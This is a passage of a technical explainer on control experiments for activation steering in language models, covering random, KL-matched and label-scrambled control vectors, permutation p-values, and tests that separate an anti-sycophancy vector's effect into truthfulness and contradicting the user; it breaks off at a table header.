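Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, we can choose d perpendicular axes, one of which is the concept direction. The squared cosines between a random vector and these axes add up to 1. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

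In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2-7B, that standard deviation is about 0.017, so about 99.7 per cent of random vectors lie between 87 and 93 degrees from the concept direction. Drawing more vectors barely widens the range. Among a thousand, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.06.

Directions that represent concepts are often much closer to one another than random directions are. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes vectors for 500 concepts in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, whose activations have 5,376 dimensions. The cosines between pairs of these vectors had a standard deviation of 0.281. For random vectors it would be about 0.014, or 20 times smaller.

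The directions most likely to be mistaken for an honesty direction are those for related concepts such as formality, caution or confidence, and some of them may well have a cosine of 0.3 with it. A random draw will essentially never produce a vector that close to the honesty direction. Random controls therefore test whether steering along an arbitrary direction has the same effect as steering along the concept direction, but they don't test these related concepts.

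A random vector is also an easy baseline to beat because its slope is usually small. Any vector moderately relevant to the readout would beat it, including one that only makes the words a judge checks for more likely.

### Three different controls called orthogonal

Researchers use "orthogonal control" to mean at least three different things. In the table, c is the concept direction and f is the direction of a suspected confound, such as formality. Both are scaled to length 1.

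| Control vector | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector with the concept removed | r − (r · c)c | Does a push with no component along the concept direction do the same? |
| Concept vector with the confound removed | v − (v · f)f | Does the effect survive without the confound's direction? |
| Concept vector plus an orthogonal piece | v + u, where u · v = 0 | How far can the vector stray from the original and still work? |

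Cho et al. and Jung et al. removed the concept direction from a random vector. The random vector had almost no component along that direction to begin with, so this is practically the same test as an ordinary random control and should not count as a second line of evidence.

Removing a confound from the concept vector tests a specific rival explanation. Xu noticed that high doses of the analogy vector made Gemma repeat the word "imagine". The direction that directly promotes this word made up about 10 per cent of the vector's length. At α = 2, "imagine" appeared 37 to 40 times per answer, up from at most twice without steering, and the quality score fell from 3.0 to 1.4.

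Xu then removed that direction and those of related words, such as "think" and "analogy". After this, "imagine" appeared only 3 to 6 times at α = 2. At doses from 0.5 to 1, the cleaned vector worked about as well as the original, so the steering effect there does not depend on directly promoting those words. The cleaning shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 per cent, so a small component of a vector can cause much of what happens at high doses.

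At low doses, the arithmetic of this control is simple. With g again standing for the gradient of the readout, and v′ for the cleaned vector,

g · v = g · v′ + (v · f)(g · f)

Suppose that steering along an honesty vector of length 1 gives a slope of 0.30, steering along a formality direction gives a slope of 0.10, and the cosine between the two is 0.3. Removing the formality component from the honesty vector should then reduce its slope by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, to 0.27, so this formality direction could account for only a tenth of the effect.

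If the effect had disappeared, the result would have been harder to interpret. Formality might have caused the effect, or the model's honesty and formality directions might overlap, so that removing one removes part of the other. The control also removes only the direction that the researcher chose for the confound. The model may represent formality partly in other directions, which the vector may still contain.

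Researchers often remove answer-letter directions in this way. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models choose actions in simple games, removes the answer-letter direction from its incentive direction before measuring the slope.

Adding an orthogonal vector u to the concept vector v leaves the component along v unchanged. If u is as long as v, the sum lies 45 degrees from v. This tests whether v is unique, because an equally strong effect from the sum would show that v is not the only vector that works.

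A report that "the effect persisted under an orthogonal control" is ambiguous. Persistence counts against the concept direction if the control was a random vector with the concept removed, but in its favour if the control was the concept vector with a confound removed. If the control was the concept vector plus something else, persistence doesn't cast doubt on the effect, but it undermines any claim that the effect is specific to one exact direction.

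### How many random directions are enough

A researcher needs to compare the concept direction with many random vectors to say how unusual it is, because a single vector doesn't show how much random directions differ from one another.

The standard test ranks the slopes. Suppose the concept direction were just one more random vector. Among B random vectors and the concept direction there are B + 1 slopes, and the concept direction's slope would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If b of the random slopes are at least as large, the p-value is

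p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the ones in (b + 1)/(B + 1) are needed. The more obvious formula, b/B, gives p = 0 whenever the concept direction ranks first, even though a random vector would sometimes rank first too. With 20 draws, treating b/B ≤ 0.05 as significant produces a false positive 2 times in 21, or 9.5 per cent of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the corrected formula for the related case of shuffled data and gives the conditions under which it is exact.

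With B random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), however large the effect. That is 0.5 with one random vector, 0.17 with 5, and 0.048 with 20. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that 19 random replicates are enough for a test at exactly the 5 per cent level. A test at the 1 per cent level needs 99. Someone who tests six models and divides the 5 per cent threshold by six to correct for repeated testing needs at least 119 random vectors per model.

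Several models can together provide some evidence, even with only one random vector each. In the results of Cho and colleagues, the correctness direction had a larger absolute swing than the random vector in five of six models. Five or more would occur by chance with probability 7/64, or 11 per cent. A test that also uses the sizes of the swings gives stronger evidence. There are 64 ways to assign the labels "learned" and "random" within the six models, and only two of them, including the actual one, give a total gap at least as large as the one observed. The p-value for the six models together is therefore 2/64, or 0.03, although a single model with one random vector could not give a p-value below 0.5.

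Raj drew 20 random vectors at each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and dose. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random vectors averaged close to zero. With 2,180 random vectors, this is strong evidence about the average. Raj also checked whether each steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own 20 random results. That percentile falls between the two largest of the 20, so a random vector would exceed it between 1 and 2 times in 21. Chance alone could therefore produce about five to ten successes across the 109 combinations, so Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive and not as a calibrated test.

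The limit of 1/21 applies to the ranking test, not to the evidence as a whole. Under the straight-line approximation, random slopes should follow a bell curve. If 20 random slopes cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the concept direction has a slope of 0.09, that slope is nine standard deviations out, which would be extremely improbable for a random direction. This argument requires enough draws to estimate the spread, and it assumes that the bell curve holds far into its tails, which is less safe at high doses.

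A few random vectors may be enough if a study mainly needs a stable baseline. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an experiment with five. With the original answer format, the average standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06, depending on which vector served as the control.

To test 99 random vectors, a researcher can run the full sweep for the concept direction and a few of the random vectors, and test the rest only at the highest positive and negative doses. With 617 questions, testing all 99 at those two doses takes about 122,000 answers. If the readout is a probability rather than a written answer, each measurement takes one pass through the model.

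The random vectors must also go through the same selection as the concept direction. Researchers often try many layers and doses and report the combination that worked best, and even a random vector would look better after such a search. If the concept direction is reported at the best of 30 layers, each random vector should be reported at its own best layer of the 30. Otherwise, the researcher should choose the layer and dose on separate prompts, as Raj did, before comparing the vectors on new ones.

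### Equal length does not mean equal damage

Vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. Jung and colleagues also ran a pilot in which Gemma-4-31B wrote 30 stories per condition. At strength 8, adding the social direction lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9 points. At strengths 16 and 32, every story steered with either sign was incoherent and contained no events, so the share of social events was zero. The random vector of the same length left every story coherent.

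Subtracting the direction made the share of social events fall steadily from strength 4 upwards, but adding it had the same result, so the fall gives no reason to think that the direction controls social events in Gemma. The direction was special only in the sense that it ruined the stories, which the random vector did not do. A researcher who only subtracted the direction could have mistaken this difference from the random control for evidence that the direction controls social events.

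Xu's experiment has a similar imbalance. In Gemma-2-9B, the score under the analogy vector collapsed at coefficients of 1.5 and above, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged up to 2. At those doses, the analogy vector differs from the random vectors in how much it damages the model as well as in its content. More random vectors of that length would probably be just as harmless, so separating the effect of content from that of damage requires a control that disturbs the model as much as the concept direction does.

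## Controls matched on disruption or on construction

Researchers can use two controls that are stricter than a random vector of the same length. In KL matching, they scale a random vector until it changes the model's output on unrelated text as much as the concept direction does. For a construction-matched control, they build a vector from the same examples with the same procedure, but scramble the labels marking which examples show the concept.

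### Fisher information and the size of a dose

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far steering has moved the model's predictions. For a single token it is

KL = Σ p(z) × log[p(z)/q(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of token z without steering and q(z) its probability with steering. If a choice between two tokens goes from 50:50 to about 71:29, for example, the KL divergence is 0.1.

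KL divergence is zero at α = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero and it starts to grow in proportion to α²:

KL ≈ ½ × α² × vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the activation. The sensitivity along a direction v is vᵀFv. Two vectors with the same length and coefficient cause the same disruption only if vᵀFv is the same for both.

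In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive F for a middle layer by following a small push through the rest of the model. The later layers may amplify the push or largely cancel it, and its effect on the predictions then depends on which next tokens are likely. In GPT-2 Small, where they could compute F exactly, the most sensitive directions had more than a million times the Fisher information of the least sensitive ones. Small pushes of equal length along these directions would therefore produce KL divergences that differ more than a million-fold. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) had already found that pushes of the same length change the output by different amounts depending on how researchers choose the direction.

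A random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, and the model is insensitive to most of them. A vector built from real activations can lie mostly in the directions to which the model is sensitive. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that random controls of equal length therefore do too little damage and make the real intervention look more distinctive than it is. This may be why the random vectors used by Xu and by Jung and colleagues were harmless at lengths where the concept direction ruined the text.

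For small doses, the effect on a readout at a fixed KL divergence is

change in readout ≈ √(2 × KL) × (g · v) / √(vᵀFv)

where g is again the gradient of the readout. An invented example with two vectors of length 1 shows how much the choice of dose can matter.

| | Concept direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the readout, g · v | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity, √(vᵀFv) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
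| Effect at α = 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| α that gives a KL divergence of 0.1 | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Effect at that α | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The concept direction is 15 times as effective as the random vector at equal length, but only 2.5 times as effective at equal disruption. The second comparison is needed to tell whether the readout moved merely because the model was disturbed.

### How KL matching works

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, chose a target KL divergence of 0.1 and accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11. To find the coefficient for a vector, they steered the model on neutral prompts that did not overlap with the behaviour questions and measured the divergence over 16 tokens. They started with one coefficient that was too weak and one that was too strong, then narrowed the gap until the divergence fell within range.

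The steering vector and all the controls went through the same coefficient search, which never used the behaviour scores. Otherwise, the researchers could have adjusted the steering vector's coefficient until the vector outscored the controls.

Matching on neutral prompts does not guarantee equal disruption on the behaviour questions, and the search can also miss its target divergence. Ferrara tested whether models detect changes to their own activations, and matched random vectors to the real intervention on a related measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence. The match was close in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.231 for the random vectors and 0.234 for the real intervention. In Mistral-7B the values were 0.080 and 0.057, so the random vectors' divergence was 40 per cent higher than intended. Researchers should therefore report the divergences they achieved as well as their target.

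### An audit of an anti-sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues applied their method to a CAA vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Adding the vector at layer 28 raised the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers by an average of 4.232 over 128 questions.

They compared that effect with 320 vectors from each of three families:

- Isotropic vectors are ordinary random vectors.
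- PCA-subspace vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized vectors are construction-matched controls. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, the control is (1/n) × Σ εᵢdᵢ, where a coin flip makes each εᵢ either +1 or −1. On average, this swaps the labels in half of the pairs.

All 960 controls had a KL divergence of about 0.1. The table also gives their cosines with the steering vector.

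| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.232 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosines | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA-subspace | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, after correcting for three comparisons. The average effect passed against the isotropic and PCA-subspace families but narrowly failed against the sign-randomized family. It would have passed there if two draws had exceeded 4.232 instead of four.

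The audit also required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst. The vector failed this test against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. On seven of the 128 questions, steering moved the readout by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. Judging by the adjusted p-values, about 310 of the 320 isotropic vectors did better on this measure, probably because they moved most answers less. Luo and colleagues don't know how readily this second test would detect a good vector, so failing it is not evidence that the steering effect is absent.

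### The shift that random vectors share

The isotropic vectors raised the readout by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent of the steering effect. This average estimates a generic shift, because the parts of the effects that change sign when a vector is reversed cancel over many random draws. At this level of disruption, pushing Qwen3-14B in an arbitrary direction made it look less sycophantic on average.

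It would be natural to conclude that 26.5 per cent of the steering effect is generic too, but the reversed steering vector suggests otherwise. It moved the readout by −3.898. Luo and colleagues do not split the response by sign, but the arithmetic is simple:

odd part = (4.232 + 3.898) / 2 = 4.065

sign-symmetric part = (4.232 − 3.898) / 2 = 0.167

If the steering vector had caused the same generic shift as the random vectors, its sign-symmetric part would have been about 1.12. (The researchers also matched the reversed vector on KL divergence, so the two coefficients may differ slightly in size.) Subtracting the average random effect would probably be a mistake here, because it would turn two effects of nearly equal size into +3.11 and −5.02. That correction is reasonable when a vector has the same side effects as its controls.

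At least two things could explain why the generic shift is so much smaller for the steering vector. The steering vector may reach a KL divergence of 0.1 at a much smaller magnitude than a random vector, and so disturb the rest of the computation less. Or the readout may level off at high scores, which would reduce the rise under positive steering and hide part of a generic shift. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

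The cause of the generic shift is also unknown. In the examples used to build the vector, the answer that resists the user always began with "No" and the sycophantic answer with "Yes". If the test questions followed the same pattern, and the unsteered model leaned toward "Yes", any disturbance that brought the scores for the two answers closer together would have raised the readout. This is conjecture, but researchers could check it by reversing the wording of half the questions.

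### Effect against cosine

Luo and colleagues also grouped the controls by their cosine with the steering vector. Their table covers 846 of the 960 controls, plus the steering vector itself.

| Average cosine | Vectors | Average effect | Share of the steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.883 | 31 | −3.404 | −80% |
| −0.491 | 60 | −0.704 | −17% |
| −0.123 | 102 | +1.089 | +26% |
| −0.001 | 374 | +1.230 | +29% |
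| +0.120 | 53 | +2.305 | +54% |
| +0.299 | 82 | +3.072 | +73% |
| +0.491 | 63 | +3.596 | +85% |
| +0.689 | 55 | +3.842 | +91% |
| +0.900 | 26 | +4.125 | +97% |
| +1.000 | 1 | +4.232 | 100% |

Vectors with a cosine of only about 0.30 to the steering vector, which puts them more than 70 degrees away from it, produced 73 per cent of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude that beating isotropic controls does not make the steering vector unique. The effect changes least between cosines of 0.69 and 1, the range where large differences would best support a claim to have found the one correct direction.

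The table is lopsided, however, with a cosine of +0.49 giving 85 per cent of the effect and −0.49 giving only −17 per cent. Every family was as likely to produce a vector as its reverse, so it is reasonable to treat the groups at similar positive and negative cosines as rough mirror images and split them in the same way as before.

| Size of the cosine | Odd part | Odd part as a share of 4.065 | Sign-symmetric part |
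|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.12 | 0.61 | 15% | 1.70 |
| about 0.49 | 2.15 | 53% | 1.45 |
| about 0.89 | 3.76 | 93% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4.065 | 100% | 0.167 |

By this calculation, the odd part is close to proportional to the cosine with the steering vector, so a vector with a cosine of about 0.5 has about half the steering vector's signed effect. The sign-symmetric part is large for vectors that are unlike the steering vector and nearly zero for those very similar to it.

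The 73 per cent at a cosine of 0.30 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The table has no row near −0.30, so the odd part of the effect can't be measured there. If it is also proportional to the cosine at that point, it would be about 1.2 out of 3.07, and most of the effect would be a shift that the reversed vectors cause as well. Researchers who publish such a profile should run each control in both directions so that the odd part can be measured rather than estimated.

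Luo and colleagues observed the cosines rather than assigning them, so the vectors in one row may differ from those in another in other ways too. They also did this analysis after seeing the results. In a separate experiment, they set the alignment themselves by mixing the gradient of the readout with a direction at right angles to it, again at a fixed KL divergence. The effect rose from 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02 with the gradient to 3.42 at 0.10 and 4.27 at 0.20. This supports a causal role for alignment with the gradient, but a vector built this way need not represent a concept. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was only 0.154.

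### Why scrambled vectors resemble the original

A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector, even though scrambling the labels should remove the concept. The four that outperformed the steering vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each activation difference has a component of 3 along a shared concept direction and a component of 4 in an unrelated direction that varies from pair to pair. With the correct labels, the shared components average to 3, while the unrelated ones mostly cancel, leaving about 4/√100, or 0.4, so the average difference is almost entirely along the concept direction.

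If we now flip a coin for each pair, the flips will seldom split exactly evenly, and any imbalance leaves some of the shared component in the average.

| Pairs with their original sign | Shared component | Unrelated component | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

When 60 pairs keep their original signs, scrambling cuts the shared component from 3 to 0.6. But it also makes the whole vector much shorter, so the researcher scales it back up to match the steering vector's length or KL divergence. This restores most of the shared component. Using 10,000 pairs would not help, because the typical imbalance between signs and the unrelated component both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

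Luo and colleagues summarise this in a diagnostic that they call A. With u for the steering vector scaled to length 1,

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖)

In the example, A is 3/5, or 0.6. It approximates the standard deviation of the cosines between scrambled vectors and the original. For the anti-sycophancy vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. The researchers also simulated scrambled vectors for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The standard deviation of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with A was 0.98. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models, so results may differ for other models. Computing A requires only the stored activations.

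The scrambled-label test is harder to pass when the examples express the concept more consistently. If every pair gave the same direction, A would be 1, and every scrambled vector, once rescaled, would be either the steering vector or its exact reverse. About half the controls would then match the steering effect, giving a p-value of about 0.5 however well the vector worked. Narrowly failing the test, as the anti-sycophancy vector did, is therefore weak evidence against a direction.

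The p-value can still be valid. It measures how often random labels would do as well as the real ones, and it requires that each pair would have been equally likely to point either way if the labels carried no information. Luo and colleagues treat this requirement separately from retained alignment, which limits the alternatives that the test can distinguish.

A vector can beat its scrambled controls without working through the labeled concept, because scrambling breaks the link between the vector and everything that consistently accompanies the label. If all the honest examples are also formal, scrambling removes both honesty and formality from the control vectors, so a vector that works only through formality can beat them. The "Yes" and "No" openings in the anti-sycophancy examples raise the same difficulty. To find out whether the vector reduces sycophancy or just makes the model contradict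 people, researchers have to change the questions, as Luo and colleagues did in a later experiment with mirrored prompts.

Retained alignment may also matter for results outside ordinary steering. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that recorded which wrong answer a prompt had recommended. Erasing the direction changed how the model began to explain its answer, but only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the recommendation did. The effect was larger than for a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it.

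Eftekharizadeh concludes that the effect was not specific to the recommendation. Erasing the scrambled direction removed a component 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing the real one did, so the size of the intervention does not explain the result. But if the scrambled direction was still partly aligned with the real one, some of the 61 to 76 per cent could come from the recommendation. The cosines between the two directions would help settle this.

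### Vectors that pass

Luo and colleagues later ran the test on vectors they expected to do better, because a test that no vector could pass would be useless. One was meant to make a model continue English text in French, and another to make text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 controls from each family. This time, the scrambled family had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. In the invented example, this balance would cancel the shared component completely, but real pairs contain it in unequal amounts, so some could remain.

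| Model | Vector | Average effect | 26th-lowest effect among 512 items | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic | 1.12 | −0.285 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic | 2.65 | 0.611 | Pass |

Three of the four vectors beat all three control families on both their average effect and their weakest items, so a vector can pass even against a scrambled-label control. The French vector in Qwen had a large positive effect even on the 26th-worst of the 512 items, whereas the anti-sycophancy vector made results worse on at least 5 per cent of its questions.

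The three passes are fragile, though. Their p-values assume that the labels in each pair were equally likely to fall either way, and none of the passes held when Luo and colleagues allowed a small departure from this assumption. They set the limit on this departure, Γ, to 1.10, which normally means the chances could be as uneven as 52 to 48.

### The same kinds of control across seven behaviours

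Raj used similar controls on a much wider range of cases, covering seven behaviours in four models. Raj tested 20 random vectors of the same length as the steering vector at each of the 109 combinations of model, behaviour and dose, along with 20 random vectors matched on KL divergence and 20 label-scrambled vectors. The controls were compared with the steering vectors' average gain of 0.124.

For KL matching, Raj used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a random vector if its divergence was within 10 per cent of the steering vector's. Raj found a match for 94.7 per cent of the vectors overall but only 82 per cent in Mistral. The label-scrambled vectors were matched to the steering vector on length but not on KL divergence. The figures below pool the four models' results.

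| Control family | Average gain of the controls | Combinations where steering exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Label-scrambled, equal length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 (72%) |

Random vectors matched on disruption were somewhat harder to beat than those matched on length, as one would expect from Ferrara's argument. The label-scrambled vectors were the hardest to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where steering exceeded their 97.5th percentile at only 17 of 32 combinations.

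Scrambled vectors that stay aligned with the steering vector could easily produce this ranking. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, one scrambled vector in 20 had a cosine above 0.875 with the steering vector. If Raj's examples behaved similarly, the best of each set of 20 scrambled vectors would often have been a close copy of the vector it was supposed to control for. In that case, 79 successes out of 109 is a good result.

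### Why the average control effects differ

In both studies, steering vectors clearly outperformed random vectors, and scrambled-label vectors came closest to matching the steering vectors. The studies differed sharply in the average effect of random vectors at equal KL divergence, which was 26.5 per cent of the steering effect for Luo and colleagues and about 3 per cent for Raj.

Raj's method of averaging may be part of the explanation. Raj steered both toward and away from each behaviour, and counted a change as a gain if it went in the intended direction. Suppose any disturbance raises the probability of the target answer by 0.05. That rise would count as +0.05 when Raj steered toward the behaviour and −0.05 when Raj steered away from it, so the pooled average could be close to zero even though every control had shifted the readout. Luo and colleagues counted a rise in the readout as positive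 for every control, so such a shift remained in their average.

An average near zero is even less informative for the scrambled-label family, because a scrambled vector is as likely to align with the steering vector as with its reverse, and large effects in opposite directions would cancel.

The calculations certainly have these features, but whether they explain the difference is conjecture. Raj's random vectors may actually have caused a smaller generic shift. Raj averaged over seven behaviours and four models, and a disturbance that pulls probabilities toward 50 per cent would raise some readouts and lower others. Luo and colleagues studied one behaviour at one layer of one model, possibly with a fixed order of "Yes" and "No". They also held every vector at the same KL divergence, while Raj matched each control to the divergence caused by its corresponding steering vector.

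The model may also matter. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), other structured directions of equal length matched or beat the intended vector in Qwen but not in Llama. Raj could test the simplest explanation, a generic shift, without new experiments by averaging the random controls separately for steering toward and away from each behaviour. A generic shift would give the two averages opposite signs.

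Neither study compared whole dose-response curves. Luo and colleagues ran their controls at one KL divergence, and Raj ran them only at doses already selected for the steering vector, so the results may not extend to other doses. In separate tests, Luo and colleagues confirmed that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the coefficient. The small-dose formula also predicts that the effect on behaviour is proportional to the square root of the divergence, but they found that the ratio of the effect to that square root was not constant.

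A matched sweep would need several levels of disruption, such as KL divergences of 0.025, 0.1 and 0.4, with the coefficient roughly doubling from one level to the next. At each level, the researcher would find a new coefficient for every vector and its reverse. The odd parts would show whether the steering vector's advantage over its controls persists as the dose rises, and the sign-symmetric parts would show how much the generic shift grows.

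## Changing the outcome measure to see what the effect follows

A steering vector can outperform every random and label-scrambled control and still work through something other than the concept. For example, the anti-sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues audited may just make the model more likely to answer "No". If both explanations predict the same scores, testing more control vectors will not distinguish them. Researchers can instead keep the vector and dose fixed and switch to an outcome measure for which the two explanations predict different results.

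The vector that carries both honesty and formality can be tested on two sets of answers. The readout for each is the log-probability of the honest answer minus that of the dishonest one. In the first set, the honest answer is always the more formal of the two, so if honesty contributes a and formality contributes b, the readout rises by a + b. The second set rewrites the answers so that the honest one is casual and the dishonest one is formal. The same vector at the same dose should then raise the readout by a − b. If the two rises are 0.3 and 0.1, then a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, provided that the effects add and are equally strong in both sets.

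### Moving the answers to different letters

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* applies this design to multiple-choice questions from NormBank, a collection of social situations labeled taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The researchers listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and recorded the activation just before the model's answer. They computed the direction from taboo to expected as a difference of mean activations.

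Because the letters never changed, this difference can contain at least two things: information about whether the behaviour is acceptable, and a tendency to output C instead of A. On the original questions, both raise the score of C relative to A.

The researchers then kept the direction, layer and dose fixed and reassigned the letters. In one version, A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal. A vector that acts on meaning should now favour A over B, while one that acts on letters should still favour C over A. They tested directions for all three pairs of labels in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The table shows four of the six possible assignments. Each effect is a change in the difference between two log-probabilities.

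| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |

Under the original assignment, the two readings give the same number, so a sweep of any length would have fitted both. After the first reassignment in the table, the vector still pushed strongly toward the old letters and slightly away from the intended meaning.

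The results for all six assignments give a rough estimate of how much letters and meanings each contributed to the original effect. Every meaning appears under every letter equally often, so a pure letter effect cancels from the average effect on meanings, and vice versa. The average effect is 3.60 for letters and 1.02 for meanings. If the two effects simply add, their sum should equal the effect under the original assignment. The sum is 4.61 and the original effect was 4.63. On this estimate, a little over a fifth of the original effect came from meaning.

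In these versions A was always in the top row, so the effect might have followed the row rather than the letter. The researchers also varied the row order and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, counting Z and 3 as the counterparts of C. The effect followed the label more than the row in all four models. It was much weaker with unfamiliar labels, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the main finding, with an effect of 2.20 on meanings and 1.55 on labels across all these combinations. The same recipe can therefore produce mostly a letter vector in one model and mostly a meaning vector in another.

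### Which part of the vector moves the letters, and at what depth

The researchers computed the gradients of the differences between letter scores to find which part of the steering vector produced the effect. In each model, they found the 4 to 16 directions that best summarised those gradients. The part of the steering vector in those directions had only 15.4 per cent of the full vector's squared length, or about 39 per cent of its length, but adding that part alone kept 96.3 per cent of the effect on the original letters. Adding only the rest of the vector kept 1.0 per cent, and lengthening it made almost no difference.

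The 96.3 per cent does little to show whether the vector works through letters or through meaning, because at small doses any vector changes the letter scores only through its component along their gradients. The comparison with random vectors is more informative. Random vectors confined to the same few directions, and equal in length to the steering vector's component there, disturbed the answer probabilities nearly as much but had less than a twentieth of its effect on the intended letters. The rest of the steering vector had no strong effect on meaning. It moved the original meanings by 0.006 on a probability scale, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector.

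The results depended heavily on which layer the researchers steered. They repeated the experiment at four depths with vectors of equal length and averaged the results over the five new letter assignments. The effects below are changes in probability differences, and the last column is calculated from the published gap between the two effects.

| Depth in the model | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
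|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the models, meaning had the larger effect. By three-quarters of the way, where the main experiment took place, letters had taken over.

The choice of layer may also explain why the effect followed meaning on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good. The vector's effect on meanings exceeded its effect on letters under all five reassignments, with 0.196 against 0.102 in one case and 0.067 against −0.023 in another. The researchers had steered three of the four models near the middle, where the effect also followed meaning on NormBank, so the layer could account for the reversal as easily as the dataset. On a third dataset, MNLI, which is about whether one sentence follows from another, they steered at the later layers again,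 and the effect on letters was larger on average. Qwen was again the exception, with a larger effect on meanings under all five reassignments.

A natural fix is to build the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model has seen any options. This cut the effect on letters from 0.218 to 0.004, but the effect on meanings was only 0.007. The fix removed the confound but did not produce a working concept vector.

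### Users who are wrong and users who are right

When the user is wrong, a vector that makes a model more truthful and one that makes it contradict the user both appear to reduce sycophancy. Their effects should differ when the user is right. Luo and colleagues therefore took 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and wrote two prompts for each, one where the user asserted a wrong answer and one where the user asserted the correct answer. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with vectors they had already fixed. They used two measures of how strongly each model favoured the correct answer, one comparing complete responses and the other comparing correct and incorrect continuations of the text.

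Testing two models on two measures gave four results. All four improved when the user was wrong, so a study that used only those prompts could have reported four successes. When the user was right, three of the four got worse, by 0.13, 0.29 and 0.13. Only the complete-response score in Qwen improved in both cases.

The same arithmetic as before separates truthfulness from opposition to the user. If truthfulness contributes t and opposition contributes o, the score changes by t + o when the user is wrong and by t − o when the user is right. On one DeepSeek measure the changes were 0.313 and −0.292, which gives t = 0.010 and o = 0.302. For Qwen's continuation score they were 0.160 and −0.125, which gives t = 0.017 and o = 0.143. On these figures, nearly all of the apparent correction was opposition. A ceiling could have hidden an improvement when the user was right, since the models needed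 little help there, but it could not have made the score fall.

The fixed "No" and "Yes" openings in the examples used to build the anti-sycophancy vector may be responsible. Researchers could test this by rebuilding the vector from examples in which half of the truthful answers begin with "Yes".

Even Qwen's success showed up more in its scores than in its answers. The share of questions on which Qwen preferred the correct response fell from 80 to 78 per cent when the user was wrong and stayed at 98 per cent when the user was right.

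### What the models wrote

Luo and colleagues also had the models write their own replies to the 128 prompts, and three people rated them. The researchers had set two conditions in advance. The share of factually correct replies had to rise when the user was wrong, and it could not fall by 10 percentage points or more when the user was right. Both conditions had to hold even at the least favorable end of the margin of error.

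| Model | Change in correct replies, user wrong | Change in correct replies, user right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
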